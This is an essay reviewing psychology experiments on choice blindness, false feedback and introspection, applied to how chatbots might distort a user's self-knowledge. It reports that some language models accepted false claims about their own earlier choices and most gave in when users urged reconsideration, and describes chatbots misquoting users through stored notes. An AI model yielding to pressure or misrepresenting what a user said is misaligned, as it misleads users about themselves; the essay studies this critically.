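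So people can accept several false details about themselves and still reject the conclusion a machine draws from them. Rejecting it is probably easiest when they have a settled identity to compare the conclusion with. A lifelong Peronist knows which party she supports, whereas Dana went to the chatbot because she had no settled view of why she refused the job.

Whether the false description is pleasant may also matter. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about their survey answers made American voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily. The feedback presented this openness as a good thing, and the researchers suspect people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

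### Symptoms

Experiments on symptoms come closer to what people discuss with chatbots. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) had 78 undergraduates rate their psychological symptoms. They then interviewed the students and overstated two of each student's ratings. 63% of the students did not notice, and a week later these students rated the two symptoms higher than they had at first.

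They may simply have felt pressure to be consistent in front of a psychologist. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* describes a later experiment designed to reduce that pressure. Eighty people filled in a symptom checklist, and a computer program then gave them what looked like an analysis of their answers. It reported four of their ratings correctly and raised two others, chosen at random, by two points. About two-thirds of the participants accepted both false ratings, and 35 of these 49 people made up explanations for them. When they filled in the checklist again, their ratings of those two symptoms had risen sharply. Their ratings of the correctly reported symptoms rose only moderately, as did the ratings given by people who had rejected the false feedback.

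Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a chatbot that misdescribes its user. Choosing the symptoms at random makes it a strong test of cause, because the same people's other symptoms serve as a comparison. The comparison between people who accepted the feedback and those who rejected it is weaker because they sorted themselves into those groups, and those who accepted it may have been less sure of their symptoms from the start.

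The higher ratings aren't necessarily false either. A student who believes that she often feels tense may start to notice tension she used to ignore, or may worry and become tense. Her second rating would then be accurate, even though she is wrong about what her first rating was. This could be worse for her wellbeing than a simple error, because the false feedback would have given her the symptom.

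In *Symptom self reports are susceptible to misinformation*, false feedback influenced people less clearly when it understated their earlier ratings than when it overstated them. A chatbot that exaggerated someone's distress might therefore change her view of it more than one that played it down.

### Whether the change lasts

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used faces again to test what people would choose the second time. Forty participants made 15 choices, three of which the experimenter swapped, and then chose again from the same pairs with no swaps. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when nothing had been swapped, 56.6% of the time after a swap, and 43.8% of the time after a swap they had missed. After a missed swap, then, they usually chose the face they had originally turned down. They also rated these faces as more attractive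 when they rated all the faces one by one at the end.

People often come to like things more after looking at them for longer, and participants explaining a swapped choice spend several extra seconds looking at the rejected face. To test whether this explained the effect, the researchers ran a second experiment in which one group went through the usual swaps and another was openly given the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. The second group later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 61% after a swap. Looking for longer therefore can't explain the whole effect, and believing that they had chosen the face seems to have changed how much participants liked it.

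Johansson and colleagues think this supports Bem's theory that people learn their attitudes from their own behaviour, although here the participants hadn't made the choice they were learning from. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of believing one had made the choice from the effect of explaining it aloud. That distinction matters for chatbots, which can both tell a user what she said and ask her to elaborate.

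The second choice came only minutes after the first, but some related effects last longer. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and others in which people were asked to choose between holiday destinations that they were told would flash on a screen too fast to see. Only nonsense symbols appeared. People later rated the destinations they believed they had chosen higher, and a follow-up found some of these changes up to three years afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's political attitudes were still shifted at a follow-up after a choice blindness experiment.

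Other evidence suggests that the false belief about the original answer is easy to undo. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then misreported three of the ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. After a short interval, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

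These findings are compatible, because a person can remember her first rating of a face and still like the face more now. Sagana and colleagues also told their participants that something was wrong before testing their memory, a warning that someone misled in ordinary life wouldn't get. Their result suggests that people often keep the information they need to correct the error but don't consult it until they have a reason to.

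### Whether people really fail to notice

A participant might notice the swap and keep quiet, out of politeness or because she thinks the researchers want her to play along. Hall and colleagues reply that they made corrections easy. Participants could say they had misread a question or ticked the wrong box, and those who objected to a reversed statement usually did. The swap was also so well hidden that participants could hardly work out what the study was about, and many were visibly surprised when they learned the truth. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* tested whether young people who tend to give in to social demands were more prone to the effect, and found no evidence that they were.

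The computer-based experiments are better evidence against politeness as an explanation, because participants missed many of the changes even with no experimenter in front of them to offend. Social trust still seems to play some part. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marchant and colleagues in which signs that the experimenter was incompetent influenced choice blindness.

Johansson and colleagues also argue that politeness can't explain the later changes in preference, since these were much smaller when participants had reported the swap. This argument is less convincing, because people who report a swap aren't pretending to have missed it. We would expect them to stick to their original choice whether or not the others were being polite.

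Some people may notice a swap without being fully aware of it. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and the 2013 paper on preference change mentions eye-tracking data, then unpublished, in which participants' pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they missed one. This suggested the misses were genuine. However, Wu cites a 2025 pupil study by Grassi and colleagues as a sign that some apparent misses involve covert awareness.

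The Argentine experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the 816 people who missed both altered answers, 60% were less confident in those two answers than in the two real ones. When Rieznik and colleagues compared altered answers with real ones of similar strength, average confidence was 74 out of 100 for the altered answers and 80 for the real ones. They propose that the brain unconsciously monitors the explanations people give themselves. A simpler possibility is that people endorsed the altered answers less firmly because those answers didn't quite match what they thought. On either account, people can miss a swap without being fully convinced, and a belief held with this sort of doubt only partly meets the confidence condition for an implanted belief.

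Another objection is that the participants had hardly any preference to be wrong about. When participants in the face experiment chose again, they picked the same face 93.3% of the time, which suggests that they preferred it. But they chose again within the same session and may have remembered their first answer. The political studies are more useful for answering this objection. In the online Argentine experiment, participants noticed about a quarter of the changes to their weakest opinions. The rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their strongest opinions, though they still missed some of those changes.

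If weak or ambiguous attitudes are the most vulnerable, we can conclude less from the experiments about people's deepest convictions. The experiments are just as relevant to chatbots, though, because people rarely ask anyone to explain a motive they are sure of. We also can't assume that people become more careful when the subject is themselves, because the study of children and adolescents found no such advantage.

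In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, which concerns eyewitnesses picking out a suspect, warnings made people notice changes sooner but not more often. Johansson and colleagues may therefore have been too optimistic when they had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. An interview study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues suggests that careful questioning about the original choice may help more.

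People can also make the opposite mistake and reject something they did want. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that participants very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. So researchers can't treat every firm denial of a described choice as accurate self-knowledge.

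### Judgments of AI text

To train chatbots, companies pay people to say which of two AI replies is better. Wu's study, published in March 2026, tested for choice blindness in this task. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected reply labeled as the participant's choice, and the participant had to explain in writing why it was better.

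The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant chose a reply explaining that the name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But when AI raters traced the content of all 200 justifications, only 42 clearly drew on the swapped reply. Another 69 drew on the reply the participant had chosen, and 71 were too vague to tell. Wu takes the 69 as a sign of implicit memory. Some of these participants may also have written from memory without reading the page closely, in which case they missed the swap but never adopted the false choice. Of the 39 people who raised no objection at the time, nine described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Counting the 11 who had objected, 40% of participants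 showed some awareness of it.

The participants also had little reason to care which reply won. They agreed with earlier annotators' preferences only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were judging unfamiliar text, not their own motives, so the 91% miss rate can't be used to estimate how often people would accept a false claim about why they left a job or a marriage. The experiment does show that people miss swaps of written material on an ordinary web page, without any sleight of hand.

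### When a chatbot misreports what someone said

A false record can enter a chatbot conversation without any sleight of hand. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a service may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. The service may also save notes about the user for later chats. Both the summary and the notes can fail to distinguish what the user said from what the chatbot suggested.

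Suppose the service saves a note after Dana's first conversation: "User turned down a promotion because she feared outdoing her father." A month later, she mentions another job, and the chatbot replies, "You told me you were afraid of outdoing your father. Is that happening again?" The chatbot had suggested this idea itself, and Dana may not even have answered. But the reply now reads like her own earlier testimony, from a time when she remembered the decision better, rather than a guess she is free to reject. The chatbot then invites her to explain a feeling she never reported, much as the experimenters asked people to explain why they had chosen faces they hadn't chosen.

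Dana would in some ways be harder to fool than the participants in these experiments. She may know that chatbots make things up, and she might be able to scroll back to the first conversation. Showing users their original words is an obvious remedy. But she would be easier to fool in other ways. The experimenters usually returned the false answer within minutes, while a stored note can resurface after months, when she has forgotten what she typed. An error in a summary can also be subtler than a reversed opinion. If Dana wrote that she was "a bit uneasy" and the chatbot recorded that she was "afraid", she could easily miss the change.

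None of these experiments tested a chatbot that misquoted its user. The bogus symptom program comes closest, but it reported numbers on a checklist, and its users couldn't talk to it. An experiment with a real chatbot would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask people to discuss a recent decision, then weeks later randomly assign them to a chatbot that quotes them correctly or one that changes a detail. The saved conversation would show exactly what each person had said. After another week, researchers could ask people to explain the decision again, with no chatbot present, to see whether the change lasted.

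Researchers would also have to study what happens when a user objects. Wu tested 15 language models by calmly telling them that they had preferred a reply they had rejected. Nine almost always caught the error, but six accepted it in between 4% and 33% of cases. Some models accepted the error much more often when their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, a person correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, and the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests concerned their own choices, not a user's words. If current chatbots behave similarly, a user who remembers what she said could probably get a false quotation withdrawn by insisting. A user who isn't sure might ask the chatbot to check, but if it no longer has her original message,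 it can only check the same faulty note.

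## Experiments on guided reflection

A chatbot can influence what a user believes about herself just by asking her to explain herself, even if it quotes her accurately and never suggests a motive. Suppose Dana's chatbot had only asked, "Why do you think you turned it down?" Any answer would be her own, but experiments suggest that such questions can make self-knowledge worse as well as better, and that a lot depends on whether people are asked to explain a choice or to remember it.

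### Asking people why they like something

Timothy Wilson, who wrote the stockings paper with Nisbett, later studied how trying to explain preferences affects them. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already judged. After the tasting, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for the students who explained their tastes.

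In a second study, 243 students chose courses for the following term. Some analysed their reasons, while others assessed every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake about oneself, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged people's choices by how happy they were with them later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, knowing they wouldn't have to hand in their answers. The rest wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then, as a surprise gift, picked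 one to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

Of the women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. On a combined index where zero was roughly the overall average, they scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

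Wilson and colleagues think people adopt whichever reasons are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a Monet on sight without knowing why. When she has to explain her reaction, she notices that a haystack is a dull subject and that she doesn't care for some of the colours, and she decides she likes the painting less than she thought. The women's written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although only one woman in the comparison group took one home. Their ratings also closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93.

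According to the theory, once the women had the posters at home, they stopped thinking about their reasons and went back to seeing the posters as they normally would. The evidence for this last step is weaker. The women who had analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them. Those who had analysed their reasons and taken a painting also seemed less satisfied than the comparison group, which the theory doesn't predict.

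Wilson's earlier work on attitudes and behaviour is more relevant to self-knowledge. Wilson and colleagues report that the attitudes people express after analysing their reasons poorly predict what they do later. Yet these people are as confident in their preferences as anyone else. So a person can reflect honestly, without anyone influencing her answer, and end up sure of a preference that her behaviour soon contradicts.

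It is harder to say whether she was wrong about herself at the time. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks point out that in the jam study, too, the students' reasons matched their ratings, and conclude that the students knew the immediate basis of those ratings. On this view, "I like it because it's fruity" correctly explained the rating a student had just given, even if fruitiness had played no part in her first reaction. She would be mistaken only if she assumed that the reason also explained that first reaction.

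Dana is less likely to be right in this way because she is asking about a past refusal, and adopting a new reason now can't make it the true one. Her father's thirty years in the same post are easier to put into words than a vague dread of the new job's weekly meetings. If Wilson and colleagues are right, she could arrive at the theory about her father without the chatbot suggesting it.

Newell and Shanks also question the jam study's method. The students may have tried to look consistent by making their ratings fit the reasons they had just written down. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused the flavours. In an early version, participants gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but only five people took part.

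Research on related questions gives mixed results. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. Dijksterhuis is better known for claiming that people choose better between complex options, such as cars, if a puzzle distracts them than if they think the choice over, but an experiment with almost 400 participants found no such advantage. Newell and Shanks also cite studies that asked people how much each feature of a car mattered to them. Most people chose the car that their own answers favoured, whether they had thought it over, solved puzzles or decided at once. So thinking about a choice doesn't always lead people away from what they want.

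The harm may fall mainly on people who know little about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who analysed their reasons scored −0.54 for satisfaction and the comparison group 0.21. Among women who had taken more courses, the scores were −0.02 and 0.14. The samples were too small to establish that knowledge made the difference, but the pattern is worrying for people who use chatbots to understand themselves, since people tend to ask about the parts of their behaviour they understand least. Repeating the exercise doesn't seem to help. In another study by Wilson, analysing reasons on four occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once.

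Wilson and colleagues don't object to introspection in general. They note that people who focus on how they feel, without trying to explain it, don't change their attitudes in the same way.

### Asking people what happened

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tested a kind of interview in which the interviewer never asks why. They repeated the choice blindness experiment with 30 management and engineering students, secretly swapping three of the faces each student chose. In two of these trials, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original study. In the other, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice before letting her look at it.

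Pierre Vermersch developed this technique, called the elicitation interview. The interviewer first takes the student back to one particular moment, asking her to hear the question "which of the two faces do you prefer?" again and to picture the photographs as she saw them. Looking away into empty space, speaking more slowly and mentioning concrete details suggest that she is remembering rather than theorising. The interviewer then asks what happened first and what happened next, and goes back over each stage in finer detail. If she says she began with the face on the right, the interviewer asks which part of it she looked at first. Whenever the student starts to justify her choice or talk about her tastes in general, the interviewer brings her back to the moment.

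In one transcript, a student, Rodolphe, says that he looked at the first face and told himself the other would need something special to compete with it. The interviewer asks how he told himself this, and whether he said it in his head. After several long pauses, Rodolphe says that he didn't put anything into words and that it was more of a reflex. His first answer seems to have been reasoning that he added afterwards. Persistent questioning may instead have made him doubt an accurate memory, and the experiment cannot show which version was right.

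After the interview, students detected 80% of the swaps (20 of 25), compared with 33% (16 of 48) when the experimenter simply asked for reasons. They detected more even though the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, which gave them much longer to forget the face. The researchers give slightly different totals in their description of the method (24 and 46 swaps), but this hardly changes the percentages.

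More importantly, the 80% includes late detections. When students turned the photograph over, they objected at once in 32% of cases if they had been interviewed and 10% if they had not. The remaining detections came at the end of the session, when the experimenter asked whether anything had seemed odd, explained the trick and had the students look for the swapped faces. A student who said she had noticed nothing could still count as having detected a swap if she then picked out the right photograph. The interview appears to have helped on either measure, but most of the interviewed students still said nothing when they first saw the wrong face.

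The two conditions also differed in length. The ordinary explanations took about a minute and the guided interviews about half an hour, and no group had an equally long conversation of another kind. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the questions never described the faces, as the recordings confirm, and that the interviewer's only task was to help students remember. But such a long interview about a single choice could itself suggest to a student that something about the choice deserved attention.

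A 2025 experiment makes this objection more serious. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues staged a computer crash partway through a choice blindness task with 77 students. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of those who met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of a group with no crash. The first group apparently had less reason to trust what the computer showed them, and nobody had helped them introspect. The groups were small and the difference was no longer clear at the final swap, but the result shows that detection can rise sharply without any improvement in self-knowledge.

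Petitmengin and colleagues argue that students who could still recognise the face must have been drawing on reliable memories when they described how they chose. Recognising the face does make their descriptions more credible. But even if the interview did improve students' memory of the face, they could remember it perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted them to it.

Petitmengin and colleagues discuss four interviews after which the student still missed the swap. Three of these had produced detailed, rich and consistent descriptions, which the researchers regard as a strong sign of authenticity. They suggest that all the students who missed the swap had chosen by how the faces made them feel, and so had no clear mental picture to compare with the photograph. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few cases. If it is right, detection is least useful for judging an interview's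 accuracy about feelings, which people often want to discuss with chatbots. In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) accept that one person's report may be flawed if we take it as a complete and objective account of her thinking.

The interview and the poster study both suggest that asking "Why?" encourages people to look for a plausible reason, while asking "What happened next?" encourages them to draw on what they remember. A chatbot could ask Dana where she was when she read the offer and what she noticed first. If she still remembered, her answers would be better evidence than a theory about her father.

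But Petitmengin and colleagues questioned students seconds after a choice, and Dana made hers weeks ago, so asking her for ever finer detail could lead her to fill gaps with guesses. Even Rodolphe took twelve seconds to answer when the interviewer asked whether he saw anything around the face, and then he described the background and the light falling on it. The question suggested that there was something to report, though it didn't suggest a particular answer.

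### Chatbots as neutral thinking partners

A chatbot that avoids recommendations still chooses what to mention and how much attention to give it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether these choices alone could shift people's values. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the fourth read a fixed text.

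The experiment had three rounds, and only the second involved AI. In each round, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner didn't want to move. Another was about a young man whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and the third was about a carer who wanted to move out of the family home. In all three, personal interests conflicted with obligations to other people. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

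In that round, participants in the chatbot groups exchanged messages for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed every chatbot to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them", and named no values in the instructions. These participants all opened with the same prewritten message asking what was worth weighing, so that the chatbot wouldn't begin by agreeing with their own view. The control group saw the same screen and "Thinking partner" label, but read about 350 words of AI-written text restating the considerations already in the dilemma and couldn't reply.

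In the questionnaire, participants read descriptions of people with various aims and rated how much each was "like me", from 1 to 6. Seven of the 19 descriptions in each round concerned personal values, such as achievement and independence, and ten concerned social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. A participant's score was their average rating of the personal descriptions minus their average rating of the social ones. Someone who averaged 4.0 on the personal descriptions and 4.4 on the social ones would score −0.4.

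All four groups started on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the chatbot groups moved to the personal side. Compared with the control group's change, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the first-round scores gives effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Most of the change came from participants giving higher ratings to achievement, power and similar values, and they didn't report caring much less about other people.

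In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI. The differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. However, in this round only, people who had talked to a chatbot varied less than the control group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, although they hadn't come to share the same ranking.

The participants thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, so they are unlikely to have shifted their answers to please the researchers. Asking users whether they found a chatbot helpful or trustworthy would probably not reveal this kind of influence, because the participants' opinion of the chatbot didn't predict how much their answers shifted.

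The cause of the shift is less clear. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research in which commercial chatbots favoured the individualistic values of Western societies. Participants did borrow from their conversations, since their advice resembled their own chatbot's replies more than replies the same chatbot had given someone else about the same dilemma. But the amount they borrowed didn't explain how far their values moved. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, and had to write messages as well as read. Some of the effect may come from thinking harder about the dilemma, which talking to a person or writing alone might also have encouraged.

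### Why a shift in values is not yet a false belief

The participants described themselves differently after talking to a chatbot, and the comparison with the control group is good evidence that the conversation caused the change. But there is no evidence that the new descriptions were false. Rahman and colleagues had no independent record of anyone's values. Participants also gave their first answers just after thinking about a dilemma, so those answers aren't obviously truer than the second set. Achievement may really have mattered more to participants for a few minutes. The shift also did not last beyond the session.

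Even a brief shift could lead to false self-knowledge if someone made a decision while it lasted. If Dana had talked the promotion over with a neutral chatbot first and accepted it because success seemed unusually important that evening, she might cite the decision a year later as proof that she has always put her career first. A saved note that she values professional success would also outlast the shift. For systems that use AI to find out what people value, Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation or asking again after a delay.

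The participants were advising strangers, so the experiment didn't test how people respond when the dilemma is their own. They might resist more, because they know their own situation and have more at stake. But they might also talk longer, disclose more and return to the subject repeatedly, which could make a temporary shift last.

### Reflective chatbots and better decisions

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a British government unit, compared a reflective chatbot with one that gave direct advice. In its 2025 study *How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States worked through scenarios designed to reveal common errors of judgment. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a chatbot called Pip, and a third had to send Pip a message before answering. A fourth had to consult a version of Pip that withheld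 answers and encouraged them to think about the problem and their preferences.

Direct advice generally worked better where there was a recognised error to avoid. In one scenario, participants had paid for a hotel meeting room and then learned that a better one was available for free. Without AI, people who had paid the full fee were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid only a small deposit. Among people who had to consult the ordinary Pip, the gap fell to 16 points. The reflective version didn't significantly reduce it. But in a choice between magazine subscriptions, direct advice made people more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look attractive.

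The reflective chatbot did affect answers to two moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to divert a train so it killed one person instead of five, and to push a man in front of a train to save five. People usually accept diverting the train more readily than pushing the man. Among participants who saw the diversion case first, the reflective chatbot narrowed this difference, perhaps by drawing attention to what the cases have in common.

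More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who objects to pushing the man may have always believed, without saying so, that it is wrong to use a person as a means. If a chatbot's questions lead her to treat the two cases alike, she could end up with a more consistent but less accurate account of her morals. The women in the poster study also gave consistent answers, with ratings that agreed almost perfectly with the reasons they had just written down.

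BIT found no sign that the benefits carried over to new scenarios without AI, where participants who had used the reflective chatbot did no better than the others. Similarly, students in Petitmengin and colleagues' experiment didn't get better at noticing ordinary swaps after an interview, which suggests that one guided session doesn't teach people to reflect this way on their own. BIT's sample was large, but its comparisons are less reliable because only 65% of the reflective group finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without AI. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

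Rahman and colleagues mention other chatbots designed for this role. Reflecti-Mate asks adaptive questions about personal decisions without giving advice, and ProberBot questions people about their investments. With these systems, as with AI journals and coaches, users' feeling that they understand themselves better is weak evidence that they do, because people who analyse their reasons stay confident even when their preferences are about to change back.

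A better test would use Morris and colleagues' method, which compares what people say matters to them with what drove 100 of their choices. Researchers could have everyone make the choices first and then randomly assign them to discuss their preferences with a chatbot that asks why, discuss them with one that asks what they remember, or write alone for the same length of time. If reflection with a chatbot improves self-knowledge, people's descriptions of what had mattered to them should match their earlier choices more closely afterwards.

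## False feedback experiments

Besides asking Dana questions, her chatbot told her something about herself. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such statements by giving them invented test results, descriptions or bodily readings. A person may rate the invented statement as accurate, start to describe herself differently, or act on it. If Dana had typed "yes, that sounds like me" and forgotten about it, she would have done only the first. She was describing herself differently when she repeated the explanation to her friends a week later, and she would be acting on it if she turned down another job because of this supposed fear.

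### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes an experiment on 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire he had designed about their hobbies, reading, and secret hopes and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and a remark about having a great deal of unused capacity.

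Thirty-four of the students gave the sketch a 4 or 5, on a scale from 0 to 5, for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to criticise themselves, and the same number agreed that they sometimes seriously doubted their decisions. Only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

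Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Forer had picked statements that were true of nearly everyone, so most students who agreed with them were probably right. The effect therefore doesn't prove that people will believe anything about themselves, though psychologists often cite it as proof. The students were wrong to think that the sketch was specific to them and that the questionnaire had revealed it. Forer points out that people differ mainly in how strongly they show a trait, and a statement like "you are critical of yourself" leaves that out. Someone who doesn't know how self-critical other people are can't tell that the statement is uninformative.

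The students rated the questionnaire even higher than the sketch. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Across the class, the number of statements students accepted was not significantly related to how they rated the questionnaire. If people judge chatbots the same way, Dana could agree with a safe remark about doubting her decisions and then trust the chatbot's insight in general, including its theory about her father. Forer didn't test whether trust carries over to later claims.

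Three weeks later, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought their memories had changed to protect their self-esteem, since he had told the class about the trick and many were embarrassed. They may instead have remembered correctly and not wanted to admit it. In either case, people who learn that a description was worthless may understate how much they had believed it.

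### A false heartbeat

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins reported an experiment in which male undergraduates looked at slides of nude women while listening to what they thought were their own heartbeats. The experimenter taped a microphone to each man's chest and told him to ignore the sounds, which came from a recording. The heartbeat sped up markedly during some slides and stayed the same during others. The men rated the women as more attractive when the beat had sped up. In this and related experiments, such preferences lasted up to five weeks.

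Valins thought the men had persuaded themselves. When a man hears what he takes to be his heart racing, he thought, he looks for a cause in the picture and finds an attractive feature he would otherwise have missed. People in the choice blindness experiments did something similar when they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The men's belief about their heartbeats was false. In a small replication that recorded real heart rates, the rates generally fell after a slide appeared, whatever the men were hearing. But the men's liking for the pictures, like the raised symptom ratings in the choice blindness experiments, may have been real by the time they reported it.

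In *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, Valins (2005) told participants after the experiment that the heartbeats were fake, but the effect on their attitudes persisted. By contrast, Sagana and colleagues found that people could usually recall their original ratings of faces once they learned that some had been altered. The difference makes sense if the men had found their own reasons for liking a picture, because those reasons would still seem good after they learned the heartbeat was fake. Similarly, a chatbot that later told Dana its theory was only a guess might not change her mind if she had already thought of three childhood memories that fitted it.

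The participants may also have been trying to give Valins the ratings he seemed to want. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) ran four experiments to examine this possibility in *False physiological feedback and emotion*. In two, the usual effect appeared with only five seconds of feedback, which earlier researchers had argued was too short for people to search a picture for the cause of their arousal. The other two used 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback, including tourist scenery and supposed readings of eyeblinks. The effect appeared in many conditions that the usual explanation didn't seem to cover. A sudden change in sound may make a picture stand out. If so, some of the men could have changed their ratings without drawing any conclusion about their own feelings.

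### Adverts as labels

Valins's participants believed a microphone was picking up a signal from their bodies. Websites collect a different signal, a record of what people do online, and use it to choose adverts. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether people read these adverts as descriptions of themselves.

In one of four studies, 188 college students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant called Eatery 21, which served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that they were seeing the advert because of their browsing and others that it was because of characteristics such as age and gender. They gave a third group no explanation. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that students in the browsing group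 were more likely than the others to say that the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon. Students who thought the advertiser had picked them by age and gender were no keener on the coupon than students who got no explanation.

Summers and colleagues also found changes in how people saw themselves, not only in what they said an advert implied about them. In another study, people felt "greener" after seeing an advert for an environmentally friendly product if they believed that their own online behaviour had triggered it. This fits Bem's self-perception theory, except that a company had apparently observed their behaviour and drawn the conclusion. The participants didn't know which of their clicks were supposed to have revealed their concern for the environment.

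But the label had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products didn't change how people saw themselves if they had no interest in outdoor activities. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, the researchers present this as good news for anyone worried about adverts making them "believe all sorts of things about themselves". They say someone who searches for microwave dinners won't suddenly feel like a gourmet.

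That is only partly reassuring, because a label can fit a person's past behaviour and still be wrong. The university's account gives the example of an occasional hiker who sees a targeted advert for boots and comes to feel more outdoorsy. Only her opinion of herself has changed, and it may now be exaggerated. As Forer noticed, people can recognise a trait in themselves without knowing how much of it they have.

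Checking whether a description is plausible would protect a chatbot user even less, because a chatbot can build its description from what the user has just typed, while an advertiser has to guess from clicks. Dana had already mentioned her father, so an explanation involving him was bound to fit something she had said.

### Machines that claim to read feelings and attitudes

People may trust a machine more if they think it can measure something they can't feel. In 2018, Victoria Hollis and colleagues tested this with 64 participants, using a sensor that measures electrodermal activity, the small changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. They presented the readings to one group as a measure of alertness, to another as a measure of stress, and to a third without any interpretation. Participants' judgments of their own emotions followed the label they were given. Some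 set aside their own impressions because they believed the system had privileged information about how they felt.

The skin conductance readings in this experiment were real, but the researchers supplied the emotional label. Skin conductance rises with many kinds of arousal, so it can't show whether someone is stressed or pleasantly alert. A chatbot does something similar when a user describes a tight chest before a meeting and it replies that she is anxious about being judged. The tight chest is real, but the chatbot has added the anxiety and its cause. Hollis and colleagues had no independent record of what people felt, so they could show that the label changed people's judgments but not that a particular judgment was wrong.

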